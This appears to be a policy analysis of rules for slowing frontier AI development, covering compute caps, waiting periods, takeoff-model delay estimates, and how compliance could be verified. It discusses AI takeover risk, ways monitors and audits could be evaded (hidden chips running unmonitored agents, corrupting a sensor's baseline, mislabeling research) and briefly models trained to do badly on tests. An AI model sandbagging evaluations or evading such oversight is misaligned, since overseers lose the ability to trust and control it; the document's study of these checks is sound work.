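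The disclosure also weakens plans to control AI by monitoring only the largest data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if they aren't already. At the speed in the example above, 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

### Compute outside the training run

A training total can also miss compute that makes a model stronger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the usual method adds up pretraining and the training that follows it. Developers now also rely on distillation, training data written by other models, models that grade answers, and extra training in reasoning. These methods can take a lot of compute, which regulations often don't count.

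A rule that counts only pretraining compute leaves out later training, and reinforcement learning is the most important case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successes, and most of the compute may go into those attempts rather than into changing the weights. California's definition includes reinforcement learning, and so, according to backslashN, does Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶. The low totals for Claude are therefore not just a result of leaving out later training.

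Distillation is harder to account for. A company might use 10²⁷ operations to train a large model, then 10²⁴ to train a small one on its answers. The small model may have much of the large one's programming ability, but its own training used a tenth of the compute set as the European threshold. If officials add the large model's compute to the small one's, every small model distilled from it counts as a frontier model. If they don't, a developer can sell much of the large model's ability in a small model that no threshold covers.

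Longer reasoning moves compute from training to use. A model with 500 billion weights uses about 10¹² operations for each token it writes. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶ operations, and a billion such answers take 10²⁵. That equals the European threshold, but none of it counts as training unless the company trains a model on the answers. A developer under a strict ceiling could therefore stop making its models larger and have them reason for longer.

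A limit on the size of individual training runs also leaves small experiments unrestricted, as a moratorium on large runs does. This is the main argument for limiting the total compute a company devotes to research, whatever the size of its largest run.

### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose a research compute cap, a ceiling on the share of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research. Their main estimate uses a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027. The company would use the freed compute to serve customers and do safety research, and independent auditors would check its published accounts.

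They illustrate the idea with an example company, before and after a milder cap of 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers whose conversations later help train models | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
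| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Conversations that feed into training count towards the cap, so the restricted total falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to other research. Classifiers need more compute because there are more conversations to monitor. Safety research nearly triples, but most of the freed compute goes to selling more of what the company already has, which would also help it pay for the slowdown.

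Unlike a ceiling on single training runs, the cap covers small experiments, data preparation, and AI agents that write research code. As agents do more of the research, the cap restricts more of the labor. Human researchers could still develop ideas but would have less compute to test them. The cap should also slow the discovery of more efficient algorithms, which let developers train more capable models under a fixed ceiling.

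Because the cap is a share of the company's compute, the amount of research it allows grows with the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a 20% cap would at first cut its research compute from 66 units out of 100 to 20, but would allow 66 units again after about ten months. A 15% cap would allow that much after about 13 months. The company would still be doing less research than it would have without the cap.

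A cap set as a share of compute also favours large companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with 500 units of compute may use 75 for capabilities research, more than an uncapped rival with 100 units would have if it used two-thirds of them for research. Idle chips count towards the total in the example, so a company might buy cheap old chips and leave them switched off to raise its allowance. Larsen and Dean would weight chips by quality, converting them into a common unit such as the H100, so that old chips would raise the allowance by less.

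felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for research, with a progressive tax on the amount below it. The cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misaligned models, and the tax is for risks that grow gradually with capability. A limit on individual training runs would serve as a backstop in case a company evaded the other two. If the hard cap is an absolute amount, buying more chips doesn't raise it, but someone then has to decide what the amount is and when to change it.

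### What counts as capabilities research

A company under a cap on research compute has an incentive to label its research as something else. Larsen and Dean's broad definition of research makes this harder because it includes safety work that also improves capability. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot greatly advance capability with exempt compute.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow progress, and must still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that passes all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research. They want a narrower one that lets companies use compute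 for safety and give the public access to models, because public access spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would consider dropping either exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

The broad definition of capabilities research includes doubtful cases, on the view that exempting a project that speeds up AI is worse than counting a harmless one. This caution can hinder safety research. For example, a team might study how a model represents its goals in order to detect deception, but the findings could also help engineers train a better model. The project would then have to share the 15% allowance with the next training run, and a company that cares mostly about its next model may cancel it.

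Small errors matter more as the cap gets stricter. If a company passes off 5% of its compute as safety work, its capabilities research rises from 66% to 71% of its compute without a cap, an increase of one-thirteenth. Under a 15% cap, the same deception raises it from 15% to 20%, an increase of one-third. Because the cap limits the total compute used for capabilities research, Westover and Sheffield worry about large projects but can ignore those that use little compute.

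Companies do not yet keep the records that such a rule would require. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says it manages its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but it based this on approximate labels for a single week.

### Customers or research

Larsen and Dean take the extra compute for safety from capabilities research, but a regulator could instead take it from customers, which would leave the pace of research unchanged. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to compare the two options.

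The model covers one company over the 18 months it takes AI to go from automating programming to outperforming the top experts. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Better AI models speed up capabilities research, tenfold by the end. Research speed also rises with the square root of the compute it receives, so halving research's share reduces its speed at any given moment to 71% of what the full share would give. Because total compute keeps growing, the halving delays the company by only 4.1 months.

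Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. At the initial share of 5%, each month of it cuts the risk from then on by about 8%. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn from models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share *s*, so learning is

½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%)

times as fast as at the start. Tripling the share to 15% speeds up learning by 37%.

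The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Gan sets its probability at 75% when development runs at full speed, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25%. Half of the risk builds up with the time a company spends at dangerous levels of capability, and the other half comes with each advance, however slow. The regulator minimises the total risk, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in the 18 months, and no milestone may come more than a year late.

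| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Full speed | 75% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8%, with the increase taken from customers | 57.7% |
| Customers give up the same value, but mostly early on | 51.0% |
| The company may also cut research, in the case that favours this most | 50.1% |

The timing of safety work matters more here than who pays for it. The third rule starts by giving safety over a third of all compute, then returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less if compute goes to safety while the models are still weak. If this is right, a law that requires a constant share for safety would be less effective than it could be.

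Slowing research, rather than taking compute from customers, gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. It cuts risk by 25% more for the same increase in safety compute. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that research will release when it is finished. Where the extra safety compute should come from depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute, the regulator should take it from them, and if they could use less, from research as well.

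That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute instead of 50%, a company should take compute from research regardless of how much customers can use, because each percentage point taken from research then causes less delay. Larsen and Dean's example company, at 64% to 66%, is almost exactly at this point. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its research rather than ration customers further. But the 73% includes free users and the company's other internal work, so the research share could be below 64%.

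How much customers value extra compute matters even more. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of compute. If it grows more slowly, with the fourth root, the threshold rises to 240%, so research should always contribute. If it grows with the three-quarters power, the threshold falls to 43%, and customers should contribute in both of Gan's main cases. Measuring AI systems cannot settle how fast the value grows, because that partly depends on how a regulator chooses to value the services.

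The model covers a single company and represents rivals only through the one-year deadline. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. If the danger continues, the rule that Gan recommends to a regulator who must commit in advance can leave a 99% chance of catastrophe. Such a regulator also does up to 5.9 percentage points worse than a well-informed one if safety work turns out to advance capability. Otherwise, uncertainty about how well safety research works worsens the result by at most 0.15 points. This supports Westover and Sheffield's effort to define the boundary between safety and capability research.

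Gan's results offer only limited support for a cap as strict as 15%. Even when customers cannot use the freed chips, the best constant rule lowers the research share only from 50% to about 41%. The share falls to 20% if the regulator lets customers lose 69% rather than 11.5% of the value of their services in the period. Larsen and Dean would accept a much slower arrival of better models than Gan's main case allows, because they want the cap to give governments time to agree on something more durable. Gan's model includes no benefit from that time beyond what safety researchers learn during it.

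## How much delay each rule is estimated to bring

Waiting periods and caps on research compute let some research continue, so the delay they cause can differ from the number of days in the rule. Forecasters estimate dates under such rules with a takeoff model, a set of equations for the period in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people at most other work. Nearly all the published estimates for the rules proposed in 2026 come from one such model, which the AI Futures Project built.

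### From a rule to a date

In a takeoff model, the speed of research depends on compute, human labor and AI labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple version by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone, whether human or AI, makes progress 46% faster. Doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

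A rule's estimated delay is the difference between the dates when AI reaches some milestone in two simulations, one without the rule and one with it. In each, the forecaster starts from today's values, calculates a short stretch of progress, and works out how much labor the improved models can do. That labor speeds up the next stretch, and the calculation repeats until AI reaches the milestone. The simulation with the rule might use a quarter of the compute, or AI labor from a model that is two months old. Since nobody knows the right inputs, the forecaster can repeat both simulations for many plausible combinations and report the median delay.

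The invented developer illustrates the feedback. It normally finishes a model every 120 days, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last. Under a 60-day wait, it finishes its second model on day 120 but must keep using the first until day 180. In those 60 days it does work that would take 40 days with the second model. The third model needs 120 days of work at the second model's speed, so the cycle takes 140 days and the model arrives 20 days late rather than 60. The fourth is 40 days late, because its cycle starts 20 days late and takes 20 days longer than normal.

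If each model makes research *g* times as fast as the last, a wait of *W* days adds *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days of delay per model, provided the wait is shorter than the time between models.

| Speed of research with each new model, compared with the last | Cost per model of a 14-day wait | Cost per model of a 60-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days |
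| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days |

### The published estimates

An estimate of delay is of little use unless it names the milestone being delayed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, all six forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Later milestones are AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work and, after that, superintelligence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post that modifies the group's model, gives the group's median date for the first of these as July 2027.

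| Rule | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
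| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A 60-day wait can cause a 126-day delay because every new model brings another wait. If each model adds 20 days, as for the invented developer, it would take about six models to add 126 days. Longer waits cause less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. This is probably because a longer wait slows progress more, so a 60-day-old model is less far behind the newest one than it would otherwise be.

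Lifland's figures also imply that a waiting period lengthens the time between the milestones. If the first comes two months late and the second 3.5 to 5 months late, the gap between them grows by 1.5 to 3 months. Alexander thinks time is most valuable near the end of the race, which would make those extra months worth more than the same number in early 2027.

The six-week pretraining delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has about a tenth of the effect, because it happens only once and nearly all research continues during it. Under the moratorium formula given earlier, a 2.5-day delay from a 42-day stop means that about 94% of progress continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

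The other rules are harder to put in the table. A release delay does not restrict the developer's research. Gan points out that the same is true of giving safety researchers compute that would otherwise serve customers. A capability threshold delays AI only until the developer has the required safeguard, and forecasters would have to guess how long that takes.

### Why a cap acts at once and a wait builds up

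A cap takes chips away from researchers on its first day, while a waiting period has no effect until the company finishes a new model. Even then, the effect is small if the new model is only slightly more useful than the old one.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has to cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of its total compute on day 0. If it keeps the same labor, its research slows to 52% of normal speed under Greenblatt's formula, so each 120-day cycle takes about 231 days. The table compares this with two waiting periods that also start on day 0.

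| Day the developer finishes | No rule | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait | 15% cap | Cap and 60-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second model | 120 | 120 | 120 | 231 | 231 |
| The third model | 240 | 260 | 300 | 461 | 481 |
| The fourth model | 360 | 400 | 510 | 692 | 732 |
| The fifth model | 480 | 540 | 710 | 922 | 982 |

The cap delays each model by about 110 days from the start, however much the models help with research. The delay from a wait depends on that help. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a nine-month wait eventually adds about 80 days per model, less than the cap. If each model tripled the speed of research, the same wait would add 180 days per model, more than the cap. A long wait can therefore cause more delay than a cap once AI does most of the research.

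The calculation probably understates how much the cap would slow research, because AI agents that write research code also run on research compute. If agents did all the labor and lost chips in the same proportion, research would slow to 23% of its normal speed instead of 52%.

Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine a cap with a wait, because the cap acts early and the wait acts late. The two rules seem to overlap little, since the wait adds the same 20 days per model with or without the cap (last column of the table).

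felipecalerof adds a reason to care about timing. A developer that pauses and resumes before the critical period may gain no time during it, and could even lose some. This counts against any restriction that ends early, including a cap. Since nobody can say exactly when the critical period will come, felipecalerof prefers brakes that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate.

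A temporary cap can lose some of its delay when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a rapid catch-up. Governments must suddenly reverse the restriction or companies must evade it, and progress must be able to largely return to where it would have been. A company that goes from a 15% cap back to 66% immediately has 4.4 times as much research compute. A government could avoid the sudden reversal by raising the cap in steps, though it would have to resist pressure from companies that already own the chips.

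### The extra year or two

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Their estimate of 126 days is about a third of a year, and the top of Lifland's range for the delay from a 90-day wait is five months.

Häggström likened Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström revised the 50 to 85. By Lifland's figures, if AI would otherwise take about six months from January 2027 to automate nearly all white-collar work, the 14-day wait would reduce the average speed from 90 km/h to 78. The proposed law would reduce it to between 49 and 57, so Häggström's first figure was about right for the law.

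A longer wait could produce a year of delay. If each day of waiting added 2.1 days of delay, the wait would need to be about 174 days. It would probably need to be longer, because each further day of waiting adds less. The six months that Westover suggested might nearly be enough, and the nine months from Lifland and colleagues probably would be. Amodei's initial numbers would not produce the extra year, but his proposal could, because it lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

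The research cap comes closest, at about a year, but Larsen and Dean expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is far shorter, Lifland concludes that this probably requires an international agreement. The dispute with Amodei is therefore mostly about how much time safety research needs, which a takeoff model can't estimate.

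A waiting period's starting date may matter as much as its length. If the group's median dates are right, a waiting period that becomes law in the summer of 2027 will come after most of the progress it was meant to slow, and one that starts in 2028 will come after AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland calls the assumption of a January 2027 start generous, and the estimate that the cap would bring a year of delay rests on the same assumption. A voluntary rule can start sooner, which is one advantage of Anthropic's experiment over a longer waiting period that Congress has yet to debate.

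### One model behind most of the numbers

Lifland's estimates for waiting periods roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both pairs of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model. If that model overestimates how much AI will speed up research, both pairs will be too high.

Gan's equations for an 18-month takeoff provide a partial check, from outside the group, on Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% in those equations delays the end of the takeoff by about nine months, which is close enough to make a year plausible.

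A cap set as a share of compute also has a maximum delay under any model. If a company's total compute doubles every six months and the cap cuts its research share from 66% to 15%, it regains its old amount of research compute after about 13 months. From then on, it always has at least the research compute it would have had 13 months earlier without the cap, so it can't fall further behind than that. The AI Futures model assumes slower growth, about 180% a year according to ronbodkin, which makes the maximum about 17 months. Larsen and Dean's estimate is not far below either figure. A government that wanted to delay AI for several years would have to keep tightening the cap or limit the absolute amount of compute.

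Changing a single assumption can move the forecast more than any of these rules does. ronbodkin divides a researcher's judgement into two skills: predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, and telling whether a better score reflects real value. AI can learn the first quickly because the results come back as numbers, but the second is much harder to check. In the AI Futures model, judgement improves by three standard deviations (a measure of how widely researchers differ) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill but reduces it to half a standard deviation for the second. This moves the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month delay without any rule.

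The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the group's current model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Before the November update, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic then convinced all six forecasters that it would probably arrive in 2027.

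The delay is the difference between the dates from two runs of the same model, so it isn't necessarily as uncertain as the dates themselves. A mistake that moves both dates by a year doesn't affect the delay, but a mistake about how steeply AI speeds up research does, and there is little evidence on this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which used METR's time horizons to set the point at which AI can automate coding. Nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach that point, or whether any finite length would be enough.

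Since August, they have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today, they will work twice as fast after one doubling, three times as fast after two and five times after three. This measure is closer to the quantity that matters than the disputed test it replaces, but a small error in today's speed-up or the doubling time still grows quickly.

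Tadepalli disputes one of the inputs, METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and the added compute causes some of the acceleration. After adjusting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If this is right, keeping a new model out of research delays a company less than the estimates suggest, and taking away its chips delays it more. Tadepalli therefore favors rules that restrict research compute.

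Finally, the estimates assume that companies comply. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, with no dispute about which models count. If a company under a 15% cap passes off another 5% of its compute as exempt work, the maximum delay from the cap falls from about 13 months to 10. A rule that covers only one company may not change the worldwide date of full automation, because a competitor without a 14-day wait could get there first while Anthropic keeps to its own.

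### If automation comes much later

Some researchers, including Ege Erdil, expect AI to take over AI research well after 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses eight inputs instead of the 33 in the AI Futures model. At the rates of progress it assumes, the median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. METR's later finding that Anthropic had sped up makes that date look less likely, but it is still a useful comparison. Even with this later date, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 in most of the simulations.

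The delay from a waiting period would not change much if automation came later but proceeded in similar steps, because it depends on how many models have to wait and how much each one speeds up research. A 60-day wait could still delay superintelligence by about four months, though that is a much smaller part of a path that takes until 2032 or beyond. If the feedback is weak, as skeptics of an intelligence explosion such as Naam (2026) suspect in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the delay shrinks to a few days per model, but there is also less of an explosion to slow.

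A research cap would cause most of its delay in its first year or two, long before AI took over the research. If compute kept growing at the same rate, the maximum delay would still be 13 to 17 months, so six more years under the cap would add little. If compute growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the maximum delay would rise to more than four years.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models compute for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete, and six doublings that would have taken two years take four. In this model, a waiting period would have no effect, because AI labor is not an input. A one-time cut in the research share would cause a single delay before growth returned to its old rate, so slowing AI year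 after year would require a lasting reduction in the growth of compute.

A cap that starts in January 2027 makes users wait longer for better models from its first day, even if the forecast for that year is wrong and no intelligence explosion is close. A waiting period has little downside until AI research speeds up.

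## Checking whether a company complies

The estimates of delay hold only if companies comply, and an inspector has to look for something different under each rule. The table lists the rules from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rule | What an inspector must establish | What makes this easy or hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release delay | Nobody outside the company can use the model | Customers and rivals can look for themselves, and only private sales to partners are hard to notice |
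| Moratorium on large runs | No group of chips is carrying out a large training run | A frontier run usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks |
| Research compute cap | How much compute the company has, and what all of it did | Every job needs a label, and some labels are matters of judgement |
| Waiting period | No research job uses the new model, directly or through an outside account | A small share of the company's chips is enough to break the rule |
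| Capability limit or threshold | A score shows the most a model can do, and the safeguards work | The evidence can mislead even when the company reports it honestly |

The three rules in the middle depend on tracking compute, which is fairly practical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon, and notes that few companies have much compute.

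An inspector checking a waiting period needs nearly everything required to check a cap, even though the record of each job can include the model's name. The inspector must also check that staff aren't getting the new model's help through a customer account. Small violations matter more too. Overlooking 1% of a company's compute matters little under a cap, but under a waiting period that 1% could run a great many agents on the barred model. A stricter rule that forbade all internal use except safety testing would be easier to check, since nobody would have to decide which internal work counts as AI research.

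Capability scores are hard to verify because recalculating a score is simple, but proving that it reflects the model's full ability is not. Lifland and colleagues suggest having AI auditors search a company's research records for any training that taught a model to do badly on tests. Safeguards are even harder to verify. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A claim that 15% of compute went to capabilities research, by contrast, is specific enough to be disproved.

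### Why most rules need an account of compute

Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors confirm the reports. He calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD, and argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips needs them, because a company could otherwise move the barred activity to unmonitored chips. Auditors must therefore confirm that the chips they can see did what the company reported, and that the company isn't using any others.

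The argument also applies to rules that only require safeguards. If a law makes a company monitor its AI agents, the company could run unmonitored agents on hidden chips.

A release delay is the clearest exception. Checking a ban on large training runs requires a list of data centres and a way to recognise a large run, but not a label for every small job. Lifland's case is strongest for caps and waiting periods. Even for these, he considers only the audit essential, though he thinks publishing the results is desirable.

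### From a log to a published figure

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could produce such a report. The company would first log every job on its chips in a database, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also include the code, the data and links to any agents or further jobs it started. Without those links, an agent could launch an experiment that launched ten more, and the auditor would find ten jobs with no obvious purpose. For a job that runs a finished model, the entry would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training.

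The company would then convert time on its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses its newest chips for 100,000 hours of research and its H100s for 300,000 hours of serving customers. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 40% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 50%. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion rates, so that outsiders could notice a rate chosen to suit the company.

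Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare chips and equipment that is under repair or not yet in service. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes. They want standards that are hard to game, that companies and countries apply consistently, and that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. The last aim is hard to meet if capabilities research is defined broadly, because useful safety work can then count against the cap.

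The company would publish its results, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would include the totals, the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also include descriptions of some of the projects the company had labelled as something other than capabilities research. Larsen and Dean suggest about 30, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked.

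A draw of 30 projects is enough to expose large-scale cheating. If disguised capabilities research used a tenth of the compute in this group, the draw would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If it used only 2%, the chance would fall to 45%, but a company that published 26 reports a year would almost certainly have to describe one eventually. This assumes that the auditor makes the draw and that readers can recognise a disguised project from its description.

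The last step is the outside audit. The auditor checks the published figures against the company's own records.

### How accurate the count could be

Larsen and Dean do not think this basic version is good enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

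How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported research figure, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for research is using no more than about 16%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21%. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company that normally uses 64% of its compute for research would then work at about 61% of its usual speed instead of 52%, so the cap would still slow it substantially, but by less than intended.

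Larsen and Dean are particularly worried that a company could get capabilities research done on outside compute that its own log doesn't cover, or mislabel research on its own chips. Neither requires a deliberate lie. For instance, a team may sincerely regard its project as safety work while its managers avoid asking what else the results are good for. Larsen and Dean would require every report to state that the company is doing neither. That would not close either loophole, but a company using one would have to make a false statement instead of staying silent, and someone could be punished for that statement.

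### Sensors and cryptographic proofs

Physical measurements could reduce the need to trust a company's log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current a chip drew during 23.4 hours of idling, training and running models. The sensor, a coil, needs no cooperation from the chip's operator. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and running a model, and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

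The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector looking for a large training run could ignore isolated alarms, because a large run would set off thousands of sensors at once. Kimpson found a more serious problem. The method relies on a recording of permitted work, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault.

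Distinguishing training from other computing work is most useful for enforcing a moratorium. It is less useful for enforcing a cap, because the same kind of computing can be used to serve a customer or to help an engineer design the next model. It would also detect only part of reinforcement learning, because most of the compute may go into generating the model's attempts at problems.

To enforce a waiting period, an inspector needs to know which model did the work. Anthropic has built a prototype called FlashProve that proves which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, it requires up to 95 times as much processing. Proving every answer would be very expensive, but proving one in a thousand, chosen by the inspector, would add at most about 10% to the cost. Such a proof can confirm that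 a known answer came from the older, permitted model, but not that the new model wasn't producing other answers elsewhere.

In the 2026 overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to develop them together and to build one fully verifiable data centre. Lifland and colleagues expect that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, would be enough for rules within one country. Checks between rival states would need sturdier equipment.

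### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei calls such evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" in his September essay, which Gyges quotes. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.

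Testing a finished model cannot replace this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the July attack supports that conclusion.

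In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Sizov reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) that the METR team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

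METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the removals and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

The categories are supposed to be narrow, but Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment of AI-driven research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. The arrangement seems to leave room for disagreement. For example, METR wrote in the accompanying review that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

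Both documents came out before Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period, so neither shows whether embedded evaluators can check a pacing rule. The waiting period would be a good first test. METR could check which models the research teams used during those 14 days and publish only whether Anthropic had complied, without revealing trade secrets.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But one month of access is a poor way to enforce a continuous rule, because a company can behave differently after the evaluators leave.

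### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from a shared industry fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. There are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

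Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may meet this standard because it is large and has many other clients, but the team that Anthropic pays has a more obvious reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

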